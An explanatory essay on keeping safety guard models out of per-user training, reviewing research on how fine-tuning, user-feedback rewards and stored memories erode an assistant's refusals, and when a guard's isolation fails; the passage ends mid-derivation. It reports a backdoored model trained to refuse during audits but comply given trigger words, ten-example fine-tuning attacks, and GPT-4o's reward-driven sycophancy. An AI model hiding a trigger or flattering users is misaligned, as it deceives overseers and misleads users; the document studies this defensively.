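# Safety classifiers kept out of per-user training: what their isolation protects and when it fails

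## Personalized assistants and the guard models around them

A personalized assistant is a chatbot or software agent that adapts its behaviour to one person. It may pick up their writing style, remember their job, or learn which kinds of answer they like. The assistant runs on a large language model that its developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests, and adapting that model to a user can weaken the refusals. Many developers also run a second model, called a guard, which checks the assistant's inputs and outputs and can block either. If the developer keeps all user data out of the guard's training, personalizing the assistant does not retrain the guard.

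The generator is the model that writes the responses. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are written θ_u for user u, because two people using the same product may be talking to slightly different models. The guard model is a classifier that judges whether prompts or responses are safe. Its weights are written φ, with no subscript, because every user gets the same ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard for prompts, describes guards as a check separate from the generator's own trained behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) likewise treats safety classifiers as a layer on top of a model that has already learned to respond safely. Isolation means that no user's data, feedback or memories can change how the guard judges a given text.

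The guard first reads the user's prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the generator, which writes a response. The guard then reads that response, normally alongside the prompt, and either blocks it or releases it to the user. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call the first check prompt classification and the second response classification.

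The response check matters more for a personalized assistant, because the prompt alone does not determine what a particular generator will write. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models and got 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious" in their source datasets, but 3.66% of the responses were harmful. This gap is partly due to the labels, since in two of the four source datasets "malicious" means an attempt to override the model's instructions, which is not the same as a request for something harmful. At least one model gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did so for only 18 of those. A guard that checks only the prompt gives the same verdict whichever model will answer, so it cannot detect that one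 user's generator has become more compliant than another's.

### Three ways of adapting to a user

The most direct method is to train on the user's own data, such as past messages or documents. Retraining a whole model for each person would cost too much, so developers keep the base model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights for one user or task. The usual form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the base model computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) formulates per-user training as finding the update ΔW_u that minimizes the training loss on user u's history while the base weights stay frozen. The user's generator θ_u is then the common base plus ΔW_u.

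The per-user part of an assistant can be large or tiny. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared a private adapter of 4.19 million parameters per user with their own design, which fits only eight numbers per user and draws the rest from components shared by all users. The eight-number design did better on all 12 of their measures, so the number of parameters stored for a user is a poor guide to how much the assistant's behaviour can change. Training can also happen on the user's own device. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) studies this setting, and one of the methods it compares has each user train an adapter from a common starting point.

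A developer can instead train on the user's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts, or a complaint. This adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people preferred, to follow one person's preferences instead of pooling those of many. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, observe that such methods usually need a lot of data about the user in advance and a one-off round of fine-tuning, which makes them slow to follow a change of taste. The model learns to write whatever earns the user's approval, rather than to reproduce what the user's history contains, as an adapter fitted to that history does. Both methods change the weights θ_u.

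Personalizing an assistant through memory leaves its weights unchanged. The system stores facts or past conversations about a user and places the relevant ones in the generator's prompt. Liang and colleagues built an agent that works this way. Given an instruction, it searches its memory for a relevant preference, asks the user if it finds none, acts, and rewrites the memory if the user corrects it. In their running example, the agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy. She tells it she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and it stores that. Later it brings her tea and learns that she now prefers coffee. These corrections change the agent's response to the same instruction twice, without any training.

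Personalization drift is a gradual change in the generator's safety behaviour that comes from adapting it to one user, by any of these routes.

### How a guard reaches a verdict

Most current guards are language models fine-tuned to classify text. Software combines an instruction, a written policy and the text to judge into a single prompt for the guard. The prompt for Qwen3Guard, an open guard from Alibaba's Qwen group, contains a task definition, the safety policy, its harm categories, the dialogue so far and the required answer format (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, uses a shorter prompt with an instruction about context and strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image.

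The guard then computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Only the scores of the label tokens matter. If they are "safe" and "unsafe", then

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the two scores. The result depends only on the difference between them. With z_unsafe = 3 and z_safe = 1 the probability is about 0.88, and raising both scores by ten would leave it there. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, use the same formula with "yes" and "no" as the tokens.

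Finally, the threshold is the guard score above which the system blocks a text. Shieldstral's default is 0.5, so a text that scores 0.88 is blocked, but an operator who set the threshold at 0.9 would let it through. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presents this continuous score as an advantage over a bare label because the operator can choose the threshold.

The choice of which labels count as unsafe can matter as much as a guard model's weights. Qwen3Guard has three labels, safe, controversial and unsafe, and an operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team scored both modes by F1, a measure out of 100 that drops when a guard misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones. On one set of prompts, Aegis, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and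 82.8 in loose mode. The weights were identical throughout, but the two datasets were labeled by different standards for harm.

A guard's score can be read as a probability only if the guard is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards from 2023 and 2024 on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident, with most scores from several of them close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold slightly changes few of such a guard's verdicts, because few texts score in the middle. Newer guards may be better calibrated. Mistral describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated, and *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.0875 for its LLaDA-Guard, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard reaches its verdict differently, by scoring how well each label would explain the whole text and comparing the two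 scores.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a policy written by the operator, reasons through it in text, and then gives its conclusion. Older classifiers infer a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining them. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning model. On a test of unfamiliar policies by Calvi and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1, and Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters and outputs a single token, reached 91.3. ROOST, which runs a community around open safety models, reports that the vast majority of the open-weight safety models that joined the community or came out in 2026 take their policy at run time.

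As a result, a guard's verdict on a text now depends on its weights φ, the policy, the threshold, and anything else in its prompt. Even a guard that is never retrained could judge the same response differently for two users if the operator pasted their memories or custom rules into its input. Isolation, as used here, rules that out too. Some guards work from the generator's internals instead of its text, as in *PGuard* (2026). A small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations is called a probe.

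### Counting what gets through

An invented case fixes the remaining terms. A generator writes 1,000 responses, of which 20 are harmful, and the guard checks them all. (The count starts after the prompt check, so it leaves out anything the guard stopped before the generator could answer.)

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

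The harmful-output rate, h, is the share of the generator's responses that are harmful before the guard acts (20 in 1,000, or 2%). The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful responses that the guard lets through (2 in 20, or 10%). The leak rate, L, is the share of all responses that are harmful and reach the user, so L = h × m = 0.2%, or 2 in 1,000. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that the guard blocks (20 in 980, or about 2%).

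More than half of the responses this guard blocks (20 of 38) are harmless, even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, because harmless responses are so common. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful responses but also raise the share of blocked responses that are harmless.

Figures of this size are realistic. The best classifier that Mishra and colleagues trained was a version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, fine-tuned on their own labels. On 6,998 test pairs, 3.56% of them harmful, it caught 87.6% of the harmful responses, and 74.9% of what it flagged was harmful. That gives a miss rate of about 12%, a false-alarm rate of about 1% and a leak rate of about 0.44%. Without the fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 caught only 44.6%, which puts its leak rate near 2%. Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak results of off-the-shelf guards mainly to the different definitions of harm used to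 train them, so the comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard. But it does show how much a guard's miss rate depends on how closely its training matches the content it has to classify. Another language model labeled the whole corpus. About half the prompts were malicious, so the harmful-output rate would probably be lower in ordinary use.

AUC is the probability that a guard scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The invented case has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. The table shows that the guard ranks 17,280 of them correctly, since 18 harmful responses scored above the threshold and 960 harmless ones did not, and that it ranks 40 incorrectly. The order within the other pairs is unknown, so the AUC could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.998. Even at 0.998, most of the blocked responses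 would be harmless. This is why Mishra and colleagues give AUC less weight than measures centred on the harmful class when harm is rare. A good AUC also does not guarantee a good miss rate at the threshold in use.

### Fixed verdicts and fixed protection

An isolated guard will block or pass a given text next year exactly as it does today. Its leak rate can still change even though φ is fixed, because that rate depends on h, which is a property of the generator, and on m, which depends on both the guard and the particular harmful texts the generator writes.

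If personalization drift raises the generator's harmful responses in the invented case from 20 per 1,000 to 60, and the guard still misses one in ten, it lets through 6 instead of 2, tripling the leak rate to 0.6%. Differences of that size already exist between models. The seven generators tested by Mishra and colleagues produced harmful responses at rates from 1.5% to 6.2% on the same prompts. Because these were different models rather than one model drifting, the range gives only a sense of scale.

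The miss rate can also change, even if the guard doesn't, because an output shift changes the distribution of texts the guard must classify. Liu and colleagues ran the original Llama Guard on the outputs of ten generators, and its F1 ranged from 44.4 to 74.6. Some of that spread may come from how often each generator produced harmful text, which affects F1 by itself, and the models are old. Suppose the guard misses half of the 40 extra harmful responses in the invented case. It then lets through 22 harmful responses instead of 2. The miss rate is now 37% and the leak rate is 2.2%, eleven times what it was, although the guard would still classify each of the original 1,000 responses as it did before.

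## How a user's data weakens the assistant's own refusals

The invented drift above tripled the harmful-output rate, h. Experiments on real models mostly report a narrower figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. If a fraction p of the requests reaching the generator are harmful and the attack success rate is a, those requests add about p × a to h. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 28.5% after training on harmless database queries. If one in a hundred requests to an assistant were harmful, the same rise would increase their contribution to h from 0.015% of all responses to 0.285%, nineteen times as much.

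### Training on a user's data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the training responses more probable given their prompts. The objective has no term for refusals, so the model keeps refusing only if those changes happen not to affect that behavior.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how easily fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, along with Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and then gave both models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that got a 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% after only five updates to its weights.

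Another set of ten examples contained nothing toxic. It trained the model to identify as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to answer harmless requests with an eager opening line. Before this training, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that it had this identity did not break its refusals, and its harmfulness rate was 0%. After ten epochs (passes through the data), the rate under the same identity was 87.3%.

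The result that matters most for personalization came from ordinary data, since most users have no wish to break anything. Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. For Llama the rises were from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

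Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained three of them for up to 20 epochs, with and without defences built into the training. The table lists attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain fine-tuning and with DeepAlign, the most effective of the four existing defences they tried.

| Training data | Defence | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
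| 100 harmful pairs | None | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100 harmful pairs | DeepAlign | 1.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |
| Maths problems (benign) | None | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Maths problems (benign) | DeepAlign | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Database queries (benign) | None | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Database queries (benign) | DeepAlign | 1.5% | 10.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% |

All four defences add examples of refusals to the training in some form. SafeTune mixes them into the user's data, Lisa alternates between training on them and training on the user's data, BackdoorAlign ties them to a secret trigger that the operator later adds to every prompt, and DeepAlign concentrates on the opening tokens of the response. Each defence slowed the loss of refusals considerably, but none stopped it. Training longer to fit a user better therefore still weakens the assistant's refusals,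 even with a defence switched on.

Some benign data does little damage. Five epochs of training on maths moved Qwen2.5-7B from 12.1% to only 14.5%. Mistral-7B started at 23.6% and was slightly safer after five epochs under each of the four defences, but by 20 epochs it was less safe than at the start under all of them.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of what makes benign data harmful. The researchers trained a small Llama model and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. When they trained the Llama model on the same questions with answers it had written itself, the damage was far smaller. After one epoch on the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer than before, and further training made it slightly less safe than it had been at the start. The damage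 therefore seems to come mostly from text that is new to the model in content or format, rather than from the process of fine-tuning. Text in a particular user's own style would presumably be new in that sense.

Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the same model trained for four epochs on the same data complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. A difference of a few points between two single runs therefore means little, and testing one user's adapter gives an operator only a rough idea of how the next user's will behave. Studies also differ on the effect of longer training. Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise harmfulness further, while Fraser and colleagues saw it rise or stay level.

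### Where in the model the refusals go

A language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, so a response that opens with "I cannot" will probably go on to refuse. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, looked for the positions at which fine-tuning changes this. They compared a customized model with two references, the safe model it started from and a copy that they had deliberately trained on harmful data. At each token they computed

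ΔKL = D(customized, safe) − D(customized, harmful)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' next-token probabilities lie. A higher value means that the customized model has moved away from the safe reference and towards the harmful one. The shift was largest in the first few tokens, where openings that signal compliance replaced the usual refusals.

This suggests leaving the first five tokens of each response out of the training. When Li and colleagues did so, the model became safer but worse at its task, because those tokens also carry much of what the user wants the model to learn. Some later tokens had also shifted, including innocuous-looking ones. Their training set held about 90,000 ordinary pairs and 22,000 harmful ones, so the pattern could differ for purely benign data.

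Zhang and colleagues explain the loss through gradients. The gradient of a loss points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Write g_u for the gradient of the loss on the user's task, g_s for the gradient of the loss on examples of refusing, and η for the step size. A step on the user's task then changes the refusal loss by about

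ΔL_s ≈ −η⟨g_s, g_u⟩

where ⟨g_s, g_u⟩ is the inner product, negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. In that case the refusal loss goes up. Zhang and colleagues found the product mostly negative even for maths and code, although it swung around zero and some batches helped safety. They also found that safety occupies few directions. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, against 45% for maths and 35% for code. A broad update that knows nothing of safety can therefore undo a good deal of it.

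Fine-tuning on benign data can move a model's weights in an unsafe direction before its measured safety drops sharply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 benign Dolly examples. They had first trained a copy on harmful data, defined a "danger" direction from the original weights to the harmful ones, and checked that moving the model in that direction made it less safe. During the benign training, the weights drifted steadily in that direction. A safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to 4 while most of the drift took place, then from 4 to below 1 after the drift slowed. This score does not translate into an attack success rate, but an operator who tested the model during the first phase would have seen a mild decline and might well have let the training continue.

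Freezing the base model does not prevent a user's data from weakening refusals. Fraser, Li and Wang and their colleagues all trained LoRA adapters, which leave the base model's weights unchanged, but the assistant's refusals depend on the base model and the adapter together. Removing the adapter would restore the original refusals but also remove the personalization.

These experiments all used public datasets in place of a single person's messages. The datasets contain thousands of examples, whereas one person may supply a few hundred. That is still enough to weaken refusals if the data is harmful, as the ten-example attacks show. The size of the effect is much less certain for harmless personal data, and probably depends on how long the developer trains the model and how much the user's text differs from what the model would have written.

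### Training on a user's reactions

OpenClaw-RL trains an assistant on users' reactions while it is in use (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The user's own software sends requests to a server that hosts the model, and the server treats whatever comes back after a response as evidence about that response. A separate judge model reads the response together with the user's next message and votes several times, giving +1, −1 or 0 each time. The majority vote becomes the reward. "That worked" would earn a +1, and asking the same thing again counts as dissatisfaction. Training then makes responses with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

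Some replies also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The judge condenses these replies into short hints, and the system adds each hint to the original prompt and runs the same model on it. The model with the hint acts as a teacher. For each token, training moves the ordinary model's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model learns to behave as if it had the hint even without it. Every turn the judge scores has a reward, but only some have hints, so the system trains on a weighted sum of both. New weights then go live without interrupting the conversation. In simulations with users from different professions, the model matched a user's preferences after about ten sessions.

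Those simulations measured how fast the model adapts, not what happens to its refusals, but the training rules suggest that refusals could weaken. A user who answers a refusal with a complaint, or simply asks again, would give that refusal a −1, unless the developer has a judge filter out such feedback before training. "Just answer the question" could also pass for a correction and become a hint. If the hinted model then complied, training would teach the ordinary model to comply without the hint. To keep training stable, OpenClaw-RL prefers hints under which the hinted model still agrees with much of what the ordinary model would have written, and it caps the correction at each token. These measures might slow the loss of refusals, but many small corrections could still add up if a user objects every day.

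The best-known case of approval distorting a model's behaviour involved feedback from many people. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

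An invented example shows how adding one reward can weaken the effect of another. Suppose the total reward is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where r₁ is the primary signal and r₂ reflects the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on r₁ and 0.5 higher on r₂. Training favours the honest answer when w₂ is less than 0.4w₁. Above that threshold, it favours the flattering answer, even though r₁ penalizes flattery as much as before.

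The case is relevant to personalization because per-user feedback would apply the same pressure without other people's ratings to balance it. A user who likes hearing that their plan is brilliant would be the only judge of the answer. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI trained one model for everyone and sycophancy is different from answering dangerous requests. Such a change can also get past testing. OpenAI's offline evaluations and small user trial looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway.

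### Memories in the prompt

OpenAI said that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that tests refusals more directly. It gives the same model, with unchanged weights, the same harmful request twice, once without any personal information and once with memories of the user in the prompt. Any difference beyond chance therefore comes from those memories.

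The memories are harmless and come from ten fictional people's long conversations about their routines, hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems stored these conversations and retrieved three items for each request. The 750 requests cover eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and privacy. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request and gave usable detail. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 responses.

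The next table gives each model's average attack success rate without memories and with the memory systems that had the lowest and highest rates.

| Model | No memories | Least damage | Most damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-mem) |
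| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

All 25 combinations of model and memory system got worse, by 16% to 244% relative to the starting rate. Guo and colleagues attribute the differences between systems to how much detail each one stores. Mem0, which keeps more abstract notes, did the least damage for four of the five models. Otherwise, the ranking varies by model. A-mem did the least damage with GPT-4o and the most with GPT-4o-mini, so a developer could not use this table to choose a safe memory system without testing it on their own model.

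The requests vary a lot in seriousness. In one, the user wants the best way to get someone fired, and in another, the user wants to know whether to sell sex. A model that answers these has not lost its refusals in the same way as a model that explains how to commit a serious crime. The absolute rates are therefore hard to interpret, but the variation matters less for the comparison because both sides get the same requests.

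Guo and colleagues call the mechanism intent legitimation. The model uses what it knows about the user to infer an innocent reason for a harmful request. In their example, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires. Several of their results fit this account. When they added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble or depression, attack success rose mainly for requests related to that theme. In Qwen3-8B, memories moved the internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones. More context also raised attack success. With GPT-4o-mini and the LDAgent system, retrieving ten memories instead of one raised it from 25.1% to 31.2%, and adding a profile of the user's character to three memories raised it from 28.1% to 33.6%.

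Privacy was an exception at first. In several combinations of model and memory system, requests for personal data succeeded about as often with memories as without, and sometimes less often. This was because such a request succeeds only if the model fails to refuse and the memory holds the data, and the original conversations contained no addresses or phone numbers. When Guo and colleagues added invented ones, the success rate rose from 7.4% to 26.8% for GPT-4o with A-mem and from 18.6% to 43.8% for Qwen3-235B with A-mem, though it fell slightly for Qwen3-235B with LDAgent. Qwen3-8B had given out "personal data" even before the addition, because it made the details up.

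The effect also differs between people. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues had a language model write 1,986 requests that fit each person's life. Qwen3-235B complied with these about as often as with the ordinary ones when it had no memories, but adding memories raised its average compliance rate from 11.4% to 25.4%. The rate rose from 15.8% to 37.1% for Deborah, who has lost people close to her and leans on the assistant emotionally, and from 6.6% to 13.9% for Evan, who mostly talks about his daily routine. An average over all users would hide that the assistant is least safe for someone like Deborah.

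### What defences inside the generator leave behind

Filtering the training data with moderation tools misses many of the examples that weaken refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in their attack. None of the tools they tried flagged the obedient-agent examples, and a benign dataset contains nothing to flag. Mixing refusals into the data helped more but did not restore the model's original safety. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the best of three mixtures lowered its harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. Doubling the number of refusals in that mixture raised the rate slightly.

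Testing each personalized model before release would catch many failures, but a determined user can train a model to pass the test. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained three "magic words" and to refuse similar requests that didn't. The resulting model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on requests without these words and would probably have passed an audit. With the words added, the rate was 63.3%.

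Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for an internal defence. At every training step, their own method, SPF, computes a safety gradient from a single example in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the assistant declines. If the user's gradient conflicts with it, SPF removes the part of the update that lies in the main safety directions and applies the rest. After five epochs on the harmful pairs, Llama's attack success rate was 1.9% with SPF, compared with 95.5% under plain fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on maths or database queries with SPF, it was 0%, and accuracy on maths fell by only 0.2 points. If these results hold up elsewhere, most of the drift caused by fine-tuning is avoidable.

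Even so, SPF preserves only whatever safety the model had, which for Mistral on the harmful pairs meant an attack success rate of 24%. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss of safety is above zero and grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. SPF also works on the same weights that the user's data is changing, and it uses their current state to estimate what to protect. If the estimate misses some part of what makes the model refuse, training can still change that part.

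SPF cannot help with memory, because memory involves no training for it to correct, so the remedy has to go through the prompt. Guo and colleagues had the agent look for memories that might excuse the request and add a short warning not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS, below the 23.1% for the model without memories. For A-mem, the rate fell only from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the agent became noticeably worse at answering questions about the user. The warning is also just more text in the same prompt as the memories, and the same model has to weigh the two.

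Memory can compound the problem. If the assistant gives one permissive answer and stores the exchange, it may later retrieve that exchange and treat similar requests as normal for this user. Guo and colleagues raise this possibility but tested each request on its own, so how fast it would happen is unknown. This is one reason to add a second check that is not trained on the user's history and does not receive it in its prompt.

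## Why a guard that never trains on user data keeps its verdicts

A guard computes a score s(φ, π, x), where π is the operator's policy and x is the text being judged. For a response guard, x is the response together with the request it answers. The score estimates the probability that x is unsafe, and the guard blocks x if the score is above a threshold t. The argument that personalization cannot weaken such a guard has four steps.

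1. Personalizing the assistant for user u changes the generator's weights θ_u or the memories in the generator's prompt, and changes nothing else in the system.
2. The guard's verdict on x depends only on φ, π, t and x.
3. Neither θ_u nor the user's memories appear in that calculation, and φ, π and t are the same for every user.
4. Therefore the guard gives x the same verdict before and after personalization, and the same verdict for every user.

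The logic is hard to dispute, because a calculation cannot depend on something that never enters it. But steps 1 to 3 are claims about how a developer built a product, and they can be false without anyone noticing.

If the operator of a reasoning guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard samples its reasoning at random, the same text can get different verdicts on different runs. The argument then applies to the probability of a block rather than to a fixed verdict. Randomness in the generator can also make a guard look erratic. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer describes frequent guardrail errors on harmless song analysis that come and go across identical requests. The guard may be inconsistent, or the generator may have written a different response each time, so that the guard never judged the same x twice.

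### Training, feedback and memory

Fine-tuning is the clearest case. The guard is not part of the loss that adapter training reduces, so its parameters φ receive no gradient and are not updated. The guard therefore stays the same no matter how many refusals the generator loses.

A developer who ran the same training on the guard itself would lose that assurance. Most guards are themselves fine-tuned language models, so there is little reason to expect their judgment to survive such training better than a chatbot's refusals do. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studies this vulnerability in three families of guard: WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3. It trains them on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, one of the everyday datasets that Qi and colleagues used on chatbots, to imitate a well-meaning developer adapting a guard to a new domain.

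Users react to whatever appears on the screen, including the message that the guard has blocked a response. A system like OpenClaw-RL could turn an angry reply to that message into a reward of −1 and update the generator's weights, but the guard's weights φ would stay the same however often the user complained. This holds only if the complaints are used to train the generator alone. A team that maintains a guard would find them useful as evidence of false alarms, but training the guard on them would give users a way to change φ.

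The system adds memories to the generator's prompt without changing either model's weights, so keeping user data out of the guard's training does not keep memories out of its input. An isolated guard should receive the request and the response without those memories. An engineer could easily make the mistake of sending it the whole assembled prompt, since the software already has that prompt as a single piece of text.

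### What has to be true of the product

The argument therefore needs four premises: user data cannot affect φ through training, the guard uses no features computed by the generator, its input contains no memories or standing instructions from the user, and no user has their own threshold or policy.

User data can influence the guard's training indirectly. A developer who never fine-tunes the guard on private messages might still train it on responses that personalized assistants wrote, or on labels from users who reported mistakes. Retraining on data unrelated to users changes some verdicts but leaves isolation intact, because no user caused the change. A verdict is therefore constant only within one version of the guard.

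The premise about features excludes most probes. A probe's input is the generator's activations, which depend on θ_u, so the same response could score differently in two users' models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) objects that external guards miss a rich source of evidence because they have no access to what happens inside the generator. It gives the example of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take over the model that processes it. By the time an external filter checks the response, the attack has already succeeded. This is a fair criticism of external guards' accuracy, but because they don't use the generator's activations, their verdict on a given text stays the same when θ_u changes.

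Memories have to stay out of the guard's input because they can change its verdict even when its weights stay the same. Suppose a user asks how to open a front door without leaving marks on the lock, and the assistant explains. The guard's scores for the labels "unsafe" and "safe" are 3 and 1, so p(unsafe) is 0.88 and a threshold of 0.5 blocks the response. Then the system adds a stored line to the guard's input: "The user is a locksmith and often works on clients' doors." The scores become 1 and 2, p(unsafe) falls to 0.27, and the response goes through, although the weights, policy, threshold, request and response haven't changed.

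If the memory is true, the second verdict is better, because a locksmith has a good reason to ask. An isolated guard will therefore sometimes block people whom a better-informed guard would not. But the guard cannot check whether the memory is true. The user may have typed it to get the request allowed, or the assistant may have guessed it from an earlier conversation. A guard that received the generator's memories could also make the mistake that Guo and colleagues found in generators, in which case both would excuse the same harmful request.

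This premise is less clear-cut in long conversations. Qwen3Guard's prompt includes the dialogue so far, which helps it recognise a harmful request spread over several messages. In the argument above, that dialogue would count as part of x. But if a product keeps one conversation open for months, the dialogue effectively becomes a memory, and something the user wrote in March could affect a verdict in October. An operator could limit the guard to the last few messages, though it would then miss harm that builds up slowly.

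If each user could choose a threshold, the guard would no longer give everyone the same verdict on the same content. Settings for whole groups reduce this consistency less. If children get a stricter policy than adults, verdicts differ between the groups but still do not change as an assistant adapts to its user. They can change if the product estimates a user's age from their conversations, because the conversations can then change which policy applies.

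A developer can check much of this directly. They can compare a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the guard's weights, policy and threshold across accounts and dates to detect any change, and log the guard's exact input to find any user memories that have leaked into it. They can also run a few hundred fixed prompt-response pairs through the full system under several accounts, which should produce the same scores apart from rounding. A larger difference means that the guard or its input differs between accounts, unless the guard's reasoning involves randomness. Matching scores are weaker evidence that both are the same, because a memory about money might affect only the verdicts on requests about money, which the test pairs may not include.

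### The harmful texts that always get through

Every real guard passes some harmful texts. Call the set of them B. If the premises hold, B is the same for every user, provided that the standard of harm is also the same for everyone. (A strict diet plan may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. The definition of B here ignores that and treats harm as a property of the text.)

The argument establishes that personalization cannot move a text into B or out of it. It puts no limit on how often a user's assistant writes texts that are already there. Let P_u(x) be the probability that user u's system produces x, and let P_0(x) be the probability that the unpersonalized system would have produced it from the same requests. The leak rates are the total probabilities of B:

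L_u = P_u(B) and L_0 = P_0(B)

To find how far apart these can be, subtract them text by text:

L_u − L_0 = Σ over x in B of [P_u(x) − P_0(x)]

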